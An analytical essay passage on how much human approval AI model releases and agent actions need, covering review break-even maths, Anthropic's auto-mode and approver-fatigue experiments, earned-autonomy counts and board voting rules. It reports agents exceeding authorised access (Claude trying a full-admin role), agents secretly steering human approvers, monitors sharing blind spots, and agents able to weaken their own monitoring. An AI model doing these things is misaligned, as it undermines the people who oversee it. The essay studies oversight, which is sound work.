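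The conclusions of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depend heavily on whose interests count. If future generations matter too, he notes, even very long delays can be justified when they reduce extinction risk. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply conceded that counting only existing people may not be the right approach overall, but defended studying one consideration at a time.

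*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delaying superintelligence has its own dangers, because superintelligence could reduce other threats, such as engineered diseases. Delay therefore tends to make humanity safer overall only if the danger from AI is high compared with those other threats combined.

The benefit of delay also depends on what people do with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose AI would have a 75 percent chance of escaping human control if development ran at full speed for 18 months. A regulator wants to cap the monthly risk without delaying development by more than a year. Meeting the cap requires safety research to halve the danger almost six times, which takes at least 17.2 months even if the company devotes all its computing to it. If the research is less than 57 percent as productive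 as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the risk cap and the limit on delay.

One plan that keeps both of them starts with safety research and then repeats the original development path. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years. These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

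### A break-even example

Whether to delay Heron for review depends on the value of the lost access and how much the review reduces expected damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month of access to Heron is worth $1 billion, and that a month of review lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by two percentage points. The review then prevents $2 billion of expected damage and costs $1 billion in lost access, so it is worthwhile. If it lowers the chance by only one point, it breaks even.

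| Assumption | Expected damage prevented | Cost of a month's delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review cuts the risk by 2 points | $2 billion | $1 billion | Gain of $1 billion |
| Review cuts the risk by 1 point | $1 billion | $1 billion | Break-even |
| Review cuts the risk by 0.1 points | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | Loss of $0.9 billion |
| 0.1 points, but the accident would cost $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Break-even |
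| 0.1 points, but an older model provides 90% of Heron's value | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | Break-even |

The last row matters because people rarely have to go without AI during a review. They can keep using the previous model, so they miss only the new model's improvement during the delay. That improvement might be small for someone drafting emails and large for a laboratory searching for a drug.

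A review also can't remove more risk than the model had to begin with. If Heron has a 4 percent chance of causing the accident and the review prevents half of such accidents, the risk falls by two percentage points. If the chance was only 1 percent, even a perfect review can't lower it by more than one point. Later months of review usually reduce the risk by less than the first. A second month that removed another half a point would prevent $0.5 billion of damage on average at a cost of $1 billion, so the review should stop after the first month.

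As with the required share of votes, greater capability justifies a longer review only if the possible damage grows faster than the value of access, or if reviewers can remove more of the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for catastrophic AI risks. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but AI catastrophes have no comparable record, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. If the review could reduce the risk by anywhere from 0.01 to 10 percentage points, it prevents between $10 million and $10 billion of expected damage. Narayanan and Kapoor would favour policies that help whichever forecast is right, such as better defences for hospitals and power grids.

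Those policies are worth having, but someone still has to decide whether Heron waits. Anyone who releases it immediately is judging that the review would achieve too little, even if they never state a number. Even someone who is 90 percent sure that the review would achieve nothing, but sees a 10 percent chance that it would cut the risk by 15 points, expects an average cut of 1.5 points. On the original figures, that person should still want the review.

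The calculation also gives equal weight to a dollar gained by Heron's users and a dollar lost by outsiders. Those outsiders could reasonably demand a review that costs more than the damage it is expected to prevent.

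## The view that approval should loosen as systems prove reliable

The same arithmetic often favours less review when applied to a single action by an AI agent. People who work with agents tend to require approval for fewer of their actions as the agents improve, whereas most proposals for releasing models would make approval harder to get.

Stricter approval for releasing a system can be consistent with looser approval for its routine actions. Whoever approves Heron's release has to consider the worst thing anyone might do with it, while the clerk who approves its refunds mostly sees small, familiar mistakes. If Heron's successor makes fewer of those mistakes, checking every refund achieves less, even if the successor is more dangerous to release.

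### What users do as they gain experience

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic examined all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and compared users by the number of sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent.

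Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action, because what matters is whether they can monitor the agent and intervene.

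I think the figures support this conclusion only weakly. Users most commonly interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither figure measures how many dangerous actions users caught, or how many they noticed too late. The most experienced users were also unusually keen, since they had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 in the five months before publication. They may have trusted the agent more from the start.

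Anthropic also randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who had built their own agents. A tool call is a single request to use a tool, for example to run code or send a message. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules prevented staff from reading them. On the simplest tasks, 87 percent of calls had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The gap exists partly because nobody wants to approve hundreds of steps one at a time.

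Only 0.8 percent of the calls appeared to be irreversible, so a rule requiring approval for those alone would rarely interrupt an agent. It would still require approval for some harmless actions, such as emailing a customer, and it would need software that could recognise irreversible actions before they happened.

People can also approve a plan and leave the steps to the agent. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

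### Fewer mistakes to catch

Suppose checking a refund takes 50 cents of a clerk's time, the clerk catches every mistake, and a wrong refund costs the travel firm $50 on average. These figures are invented. If Heron gets 5 percent of refunds wrong, 100 checks cost $50 and save $250. If a better version gets only 0.2 percent wrong, the same checks save $10. The firm should stop checking every refund once the error rate falls below 1 percent.

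Something like this seems to have happened inside Anthropic. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The argument assumes that each mistake does no more damage than before. If the firm lets Heron sign contracts with hotels because it has improved, a mistake might cost $50,000. A 50-cent check would then be worthwhile even if Heron made only one mistake in 50,000 contracts. The argument also depends on how reliable the system is at the particular task, and Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability can lag well behind capability.

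### The cost of waiting

As agents get faster, the time they spend waiting for people matters more. Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes and then waits 10 minutes for an answer. Removing the wait would make it twice as fast. If a newer agent does the same work in 2.5 minutes but still waits 10, removing the wait would make it five times as fast.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that waiting for human input took up around 80 percent of the time in Anthropic staff's Claude sessions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, connects this figure to Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. Removing a share *w* of the total time makes a process 1/(1 − *w*) times as fast, so removing all the waiting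 would make these sessions about five times as fast.

The last reductions in waiting speed up work the most. If a 100-minute session includes 80 minutes of waiting, halving the wait shortens the session to 60 minutes, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Removing the rest of the wait shortens it from 60 minutes to 20, which triples the speed. A company that has already automated most of its work therefore has the strongest reason to remove the remaining approvals.

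A fivefold speedup is an upper limit, though, because an agent also waits while its user is in a meeting or deciding what to ask for next. If approvals accounted for only a tenth of the waiting, removing them would make sessions about 9 percent faster. An idle agent isn't necessarily much of a loss either. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the workforce study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

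The shortage of human attention is a better argument for loosening approval. By August 2026, agents' working hours in interactive sessions outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). People in that position who have to approve every routine step will have less attention left for a dangerous one.

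Users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time many stop reading them closely. Some turn the prompts off. Auto mode instead lets a second AI model decide, and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it let through 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 10 to 30 percent. Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise run without any checks, and warns that it doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

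### Earning autonomy with a clean record

An agent could also start out needing approval for every action and need it less often as it proves reliable. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) describe a system that keeps a separate count of approvals for each kind of action on each resource. A refusal resets the count to zero, and once the count reaches a set number, the agent no longer has to ask for that kind of action on that resource. An agent might therefore be free to edit a project's documents but still need approval to change its code. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which makes the system.

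The number depends on the error rate the user will accept. Suppose that is 5 percent. An agent that really errs 5 percent of the time has a 0.95⁵⁹ chance of getting 59 actions right in a row, which is about 4.9 percent. With 58 actions the chance is still slightly above 5 percent. So 59 is the smallest number that gives 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 5 percent. In general, for an accepted error rate *r*,

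*N* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*), rounded up

Ten clean approvals, a common rule of thumb, are much weaker evidence, because an agent that errs 25.9 percent of the time still has a 5 percent chance of passing all ten. Taneja and Weber criticise the rule but admit that their product still uses it by default.

Reaching 59 in a row takes many more than 59 reviews, because each refusal restarts the count. If *p* is the chance that an action is right, the average number of reviews is

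(1 − *p*ᴺ) / ((1 − *p*)*p*ᴺ)

With *p* = 0.95 and *N* = 59, the formula gives 392, which matches the figure in Taneja and Weber's table. They describe all 392 as approvals, but about 20 would be refusals, which the formula also counts.

| Accepted error rate | Clean approvals needed in a row | Average reviews, if the true error rate is the same | Examples of suggested uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 | Reading files, editing documents, running tests |
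| 5% | 59 | 392 | Ordinary commands |
| 2% | 149 | 965 | Changes to important code |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 | None; shown for comparison |

With the requirement still at 59, an agent that errs 1 percent of the time needs about 81 reviews on average to pass, while one that errs 10 percent of the time needs about 5,000. The second agent does eventually pass, because this rule lets an agent keep trying until it has a lucky run. The 95 percent confidence applies only to a single batch of 59 actions chosen in advance. At 100 refunds a day, a version of Heron that got a tenth of them wrong would stop needing approval after about 50 days. The travel firm could prevent this by limiting the number of attempts.

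The count also depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. If the clerk notices half of Heron's mistakes, 59 clean approvals rule out error rates above about 10 percent, rather than 5. If the clerk approves everything, any agent will have a perfect record. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that the record covers only actions under review, whereas the firm needs to know how Heron will behave once nobody is reviewing it.

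### Why a clean record can't cover rare, grave actions

A 5 percent error rate may be tolerable for refunds but not for actions that could cause a disaster. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an agent makes a catastrophic mistake less than once in a million actions requires about 3 million error-free approvals in a row. Taneja and Weber calculate that even at a 0.5 percent error rate, 1,000 unsupervised actions bring five failures on average and a 99.3 percent chance of at least one.

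Some decisions also happen too rarely to build up a record. If Alder released two frontier models a year, 59 releases would take almost 30 years. Each would involve a different model, so early successes would be poor evidence about later releases. The formula treats actions as independent draws from the same source, which poorly describes an agent facing its first hard case, or one that behaves well because it expects to be checked.

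Taneja and Weber therefore divide actions into 33 classes and never waive approval for 13 of them, however good the agent's record. Those 13 include deleting data, using stored passwords, and downloading and running code from the internet, none of which is easier to undo when the agent has a clean history.

They also tested how much work this leaves for people. An agent followed the installation instructions for 53 software add-ons, chosen because their instructions included at least one of the 13 kinds of action. The system stopped it 170 times, 145 of them for ordinary commands. Waiving approval for those would have left 25 stops, or about one for every two add-ons. Ordinary commands were the actions that least needed a person, and the firm could stop requiring approval for them without loosening the rule for the rest.

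### Decisions people might keep

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, would keep some approvals even if AI systems became very reliable. In a talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he imagines a future in which AI does basically what its developers intend and outperforms people at nearly every job. Companies run by AI would decide faster than those run by people, so owners would have a strong incentive to hand over control. Schulman proposes training capable systems to ask a person before any consequential action, such as firing someone or making a large payment. He calls this a leash, which the AI system would enforce on itself.

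The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits. The system might need to teach them the background first, and perhaps quiz them. This is much stricter than clicking a button, and it would have to apply to far fewer decisions. If each approval took 20 minutes, a manager could complete only 24 in an eight-hour day.

The travel firm requires approval to catch mistakes, so it can stop checking when mistakes become rare. But Schulman wants approval so that people keep control of the future, and even an agent that never made a mistake would still have to ask. A clean record gives someone who shares that aim no reason to give up these approvals, though they might reasonably let the agent handle everything routine.

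He concedes that the idea has serious flaws. Businesses would press to drop the leash because it slows them down. Regulators might also extend it to work that AI should be free to do, as he thinks happened when a union lobbied to keep conductors on New York's subway trains. A system that enforces its own limits also has to be trustworthy already, since a deceptive one could act without asking for approval.

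AI companies still reserve their most consequential decisions for people, such as whether to start a costly training run or deploy a model. Pistillo and colleagues call the gradual transfer of AI research to agents "handoff", and find that it has advanced most in doing the work and least in making decisions. Drawing on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they report that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude led a task if it did most of the work from a broad request while people supervised it and approved the result.

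Pistillo and colleagues found it unclear which decisions companies would reserve for humans no matter how capable their agents became. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" as agents do more of its research, but it hasn't said which. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of reserved decisions and to report any case in which an agent makes one of them. They suggest the list might include shutting down agents and weakening their monitoring. Reserving the second seems especially important to me, because an agent that can weaken its own monitoring can make every later check less useful.

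Checking afterwards is a poor substitute for approval when an agent can do serious damage quickly. In one incident at OpenAI, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. People also see very little of what agents do. At Anthropic, people read about 50 transcripts a week out of an estimated 50 to 100 million, according to Pistillo and colleagues, which is at most one in a million.

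Leaving the final decision to a human may not achieve much if agents prepare the options. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. People would have chosen some of those options anyway, so the agents changed fewer than 86 percent of the decisions. But a chief executive deciding whether to release a model may face the same problem, because agents now help build the safety tests and summarise the results.

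Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies test human approvers by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones the approvers reject. US airport security does something similar when it inserts images of fake weapons into its staff's X-ray screens. AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors in a similar way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

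## Do human approvers catch dangerous actions?

The case for requiring more approval depends on approvers noticing when something is wrong. Anthropic has tested this with Claude Code, much as airports test their X-ray staff.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. As they worked, the agent asked their permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The dangerous command did not run even if a tester approved it.

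Testers refused only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, the automated check that can stand in for the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's catch rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is often called approval fatigue, and it suggests that unnecessary prompts make people less likely to catch dangerous commands.

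Anthropic also reports how often one reviewer caught what the other allowed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person acting as a second line of defence needs to catch the commands that the automated check misses. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that got past it, or about 5 percent. They would have caught about 16 if they had been as alert to those commands as to the others. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, so commands that the software fails to recognise as dangerous are probably hard for people to recognise too. Adding the tester to the automated check raises the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

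Adding more reviewers is an expensive way to close the gap. If they erred independently and each caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, it would take 16 of them to match the automated check. If they were as tired as the testers were after 50 prompts, it would take 43. They would also stop a lot of harmless work. Claude Code's users refuse about 3 percent of all permission prompts. If each of the 16 reviewers wrongly refused harmless commands at that rate, 39 percent of harmless commands would draw at least one refusal.

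An approval from such a reviewer also gives little reassurance. Suppose 10 commands in every 1,000 are dangerous, and a reviewer approves 97 percent of the harmless ones and 86 percent of the dangerous ones. About 9 in every 1,000 approved commands would still be dangerous. The automated check would reduce that to about 1 in 1,000.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial reason to want auto mode to do well. Among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes. The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous", and the check presumably handles that kind best. In Anthropic's earlier test, the check missed 17 percent of the real cases. Apollo Research planted synthetic failures in coding sessions and found a miss rate of 12 percent, which fell to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the check. Those failures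 were harder to spot than most real ones, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the check would have to be far worse than any of these tests suggest to do as badly as the testers.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and they might have read the prompt more carefully if their own databases had been at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so planted flaws probably make reviewers look better than they are. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

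Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm scored 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode.

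Flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2 in every 10,000 sessions do serious harm under either system, and that the software flags 32 manual sessions and 83 auto mode sessions per 10,000, including those 2. Then 6.3 percent of flagged manual sessions and 2.4 percent of flagged auto mode sessions would be harmful, even though auto mode prevented nothing. People who choose auto mode may also use Claude for different work. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds little evidence.

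Users refuse 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of the permission prompts. Some may refuse a plan because they prefer another design, rather than because they spotted a danger. But the refusals show that people will disagree with the agent when they have an opinion about the question and aren't asked it a hundred times a day. That favours having people approve plans and software approve most of the steps.

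A plan doesn't reveal every step, though. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode detected the mismatch. A plan to "grant read-only billing access" would have given a manager no reason to object. Anthropic's advice to keep human review for high-stakes actions therefore still makes sense, but the experiment gives no reason to expect people to review them well after a long day of prompts. The advice works best for people who see few other prompts.

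None of this evidence covers the specialists who review alarms from automated monitors. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI lists reliability standards for these specialists as future work. The number of alarms alone could overwhelm them. If an incident produced 5,000 alarms and Anthropic's reviewers kept to their usual 50 or so a week, they would need almost two years to read them all.

### How many yes votes a decision needs

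The 13.6 percent figure doesn't carry over to Alder's board, which meets twice a year to decide on a release. Its members have weeks to read the evidence and can discuss it with each other, unlike a programmer on the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. There is, however, a theory of how many fallible reviewers a decision needs.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, treat each vote as evidence. Unlike the voters in Buchanan and Tullock's theory, who vote differently because their interests differ, the reviewers here all want to release Heron if it is safe and refuse if it is dangerous, but each may misjudge which it is. A reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time votes yes on 80 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones. A yes vote from this reviewer therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by four, and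 a no vote divides them by four.

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, extended the theory to cases where one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose Heron is as likely to be dangerous as safe before anyone votes, and that releasing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. The board should approve only if the odds of safety are at least 100 to 1. Three more yes votes than no votes gives odds of 4³, or 64 to 1, which is too low, but a lead of four gives 256 to 1. If the harm is 10,000 times the good, the board needs a lead of seven, since 4⁶ is 4,096 and 4⁷ is 16,384.

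In general, if reviewers are right with probability *p*, the yes votes must outnumber the no votes by at least

ln(*R* × *D*) / ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *R* is the loss divided by the gain and *D* is the odds of danger before the vote. With even odds, *D* is 1.

What matters is the lead, so the required share depends on the size of the board.

| Board size | Votes needed if the loss is 100 times the gain | Votes needed if the loss is 10,000 times the gain |
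|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (100%) | Even 5 are not enough |
| 10 | 7 (70%) | 9 (90%) |
| 20 | 12 (60%) | 14 (70%) |
| 100 | 52 (52%) | 54 (54%) |

This supports tightening approval slowly as the stakes rise. Multiplying the loss by 100 adds between three and four votes to the required lead. On a board of 20, that raises the requirement from 12 votes to 14, still far short of unanimity.

Reviewers' accuracy can matter more than the stakes. If Heron's successor is harder to judge and reviewers are right only 60 percent of the time, each yes vote multiplies the odds by 1.5. A loss 10,000 times the gain then requires a lead of 23 instead of 7. The rule can also give better reviewers more weight, and one who is right 95 percent of the time should count for about as much as two who are right 80 percent of the time. For a small board, replacing a weak reviewer with a strong one may therefore improve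 decisions more than raising the required share of yes votes.

The required margin also depends on the share of models that are dangerous. If only one model in 1,000 is dangerous, and releasing a dangerous one would lose 10,000 times what releasing a safe one would gain, approval should require two more votes for release than against. People who argue over how strict a release board should be may actually disagree about that share.

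If a reviewer, like Anthropic's testers, approves 97 percent of harmless requests and 86 percent of dangerous ones, their yes vote multiplies the odds that a request is safe by only about 1.12. Suppose a request is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and approving a dangerous one loses 100 times what approving a safe one gains. Approval would then be justified only if 40 such reviewers all said yes. If each reviewer were right 80 percent of the time, four yes votes would be enough.

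### When reviewers fail together

The calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. As with layers of review, shared evidence or training breaks that assumption. Suppose a tenth of dangerous models have a flaw that nobody on the board can see, so the board votes on them exactly as it votes on safe ones. Then yes votes, however many, can raise the odds that a model is safe by at most a factor of ten. If the odds start even and releasing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good, no number of yes votes would justify a release.

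The board would need a reviewer or a test that could detect the hidden flaw, and an automated check won't necessarily do so. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, and the overlap in Anthropic's experiment suggests that monitors also share some with people.

Voting rules can also change how reviewers use what they know. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, considered a jury that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt may reason that, in that case, the other eleven have seen something convincing, and so vote to convict too. If everyone reasons this way, unanimity protects innocent defendants much less than it appears to.

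The same reasoning applies to a board that must approve Heron unanimously. Suppose its 20 members are each right 80 percent of the time, the starting odds are even, and the loss is 100 times the gain. In the model's equilibrium, a member who sees a warning sign still votes yes about 59 percent of the time.

| Rule for a board of 20 | Dangerous models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|
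| Unanimity, everyone votes on their own evidence | Almost none | 1% |
| Unanimity, with strategic voting | 0.03% | 18% |
| 12 of 20 | 0.01% | 99% |

In this example, strategic voting makes unanimity worse than a 60 percent rule on both counts. The result depends on members voting without first discussing what they have seen. Real boards talk, and a member who describes the warning sign before the vote lets the others take it into account. In the laboratory juries of *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000), many people did vote against their own evidence under unanimity, but the group verdicts did not show the extra wrongful convictions that the theory predicts. A board should share its evidence before it votes, especially if one no is enough to block.

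Members who hear a confident colleague first in a discussion may stop thinking for themselves, so it makes sense for each member to write down a judgment before the group discusses the evidence and then votes.

### Relying on the other reviewer

Reviewers may also put in less effort because someone else is checking. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) identified three ways that adding guards can make nuclear sites less safe. The guards may share a weakness or introduce a new one, for example if one of them works for thieves. Each guard may leave the work to the others. And managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

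Suppose one reviewer working alone catches half of the dangerous requests. Two reviewers who are just as careful and work independently would catch 75 percent. If each relaxes and catches only a quarter, the pair catches about 44 percent (1 − 0.75²), less than one reviewer working alone. In this example, adding a second reviewer helps only if each still catches more than about 29 percent.

Hospitals have used human approval for decades by asking two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it. *Administering restricted medications in hospital* (Kruse et al., 1992) compared one nurse with two and found that errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines with the second nurse. The second nurse therefore prevented about 29% of the errors, which is a real gain but much smaller than two careful, independent checks should give.

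Whether a second check catches errors seems to depend a lot on how it is done. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. For medicines that required a check by two nurses, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. Only about 1 percent of the required double checks were fully independent. In nearly all the others, the second nurse knew the first nurse's result before checking.

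Results were better in a simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*. Nurses who double-checked caught a wrong dose 33 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who didn't. For a wrong vial, the figures were 100 and 54 percent. The trial was small, and people are probably more careful in a simulation than on a busy ward, but the results suggest that a second reviewer can be worth having when the check really takes place.

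The EU's two-person rule for facial matches rightly requires the two confirmations to be separate. In practice, that depends on whether the second person can see the first one's answer. Alder could apply the same principle to Heron by hiding each layer's conclusion from the next layer's reviewers until they have recorded their own.

### When the agent prepares the decision

An approver who never sees a colleague's answer may still see the agent's, which can strongly influence the decision. In the trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option their agent secretly favoured 86 percent of the time. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of working out what causes what, to analyse data with Claude Code. The analysis was for a fictional farming cooperative deciding whether to expand or end an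 advice service for its members.

The specialists had to make four choices before recommending what the cooperative should do. One was whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. Each choice had two defensible answers, and a separate coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that answer, under instructions not to alter the data and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other answer. Nobody told the participants about the coin flips.

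Chance alone would have produced 50 percent agreement with the agent on the four choices. A better measure of the agent's effect is the 72-percentage-point increase in an option's popularity when the agent favoured it. On the simplest reading, the agent's view determined 72 percent of the choices. People would have made the other 28 percent the same way regardless, and half of those matched the agent's view by chance, which gives 72 + 14 = 86 percent agreement.

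Participants who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed, according to KIberblick's German account of the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). In most cases, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position. For 39 percent of the choices, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

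The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. However, the agent's four earlier positions alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. An approver who makes the final decision independently can still reach the recommendation that the agent's earlier choices favor.

More than half the participants considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Approvers' own accounts are therefore poor evidence of whether they exercised independent judgment. Examining the finished work may not help much either. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, points out that the code and calculations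 can all be correct while the recommendation depends on choices the analyst hardly considered.

Both answers in the trial were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial doesn't show that people would approve something dangerous. The agent had been told to argue for one side, and the participants were new to farming. The agent's help also seems to have improved the work. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, puts the rate of serious errors at 55 percent for analyses done without AI and 6 percent for those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A company that banned agents from preparing decisions would lose those gains.

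In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent. Those whose agent had a hidden incentive moved towards harmful options significantly more often than those with a neutral agent. Both groups had rated the options similarly beforehand, so the difference came from the conversation.

Expertise does not reliably protect reviewers from being misled. In Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers caught fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Six is a small sample, but a release board would want reviewers this skilled. In another study,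 a manipulated asking price swayed estate agents' valuations as much as students' valuations. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents mostly denied it.

Greater capability may make this worse. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people keep the skill needed to check a task by doing it, so reviewers become less able to check a system as it takes over more of the work. It cites simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55 percent of the time when the automation was wrong, even though the information they needed was in front of them. The claim about lost skill rests more on reasoning than on measurements of people reviewing AI. Even so, it is a reason for reviewers to regularly do some of the work unaided, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

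In a separate check by Herdağdelen and colleagues, the agent made the same five choices in 91 percent of runs when nobody told it what to favour. This may be the most troubling result for a board. If every member of Alder's board prepared with the same model, they could all start from the same choices, and 20 yes votes would be much weaker evidence than the formula assumes. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Alder could also have a few members study the raw test results without an agent and record their votes before reading anyone else's briefing.

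## What stricter approval has cost and prevented outside AI

Strict approval rules also stop or delay things that would have done no harm. No AI approval rule has been in force long enough to measure this well, though a voluntary US review of new models that began in 2026 provides some early evidence. Outside AI, American states, the European Union and safety regulators have tightened and loosened approval rules often enough to provide better evidence.

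Stricter approval can delay decisions or cause deadlock, in which a proposal with wide support never passes. Neither is a loss if the proposal was bad, so it also matters what the rule blocked.

### California's late budgets

From 1933 to 2010, California's legislature needed two thirds of the votes in each house to pass a budget. The state constitution set a deadline of 15 June, about two weeks before the fiscal year began. Between 1980 and mid-2010, the legislature met that deadline five times, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 25* (2010), and the state had a final budget by the start of the fiscal year only ten times. The last budget under the old rule came 100 days into the fiscal year, which ABC7 News reported as a record.

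In November 2010 California voters approved Proposition 25, which let a simple majority of the legislature pass the budget but kept the two-thirds rule for taxes. The legislature passed the next budget on time. The Los Angeles Times column *Proposition 25 proves its worth* (2011) credited the new rule and said the budget was only the sixth in 25 years to be ready by the start of the fiscal year.

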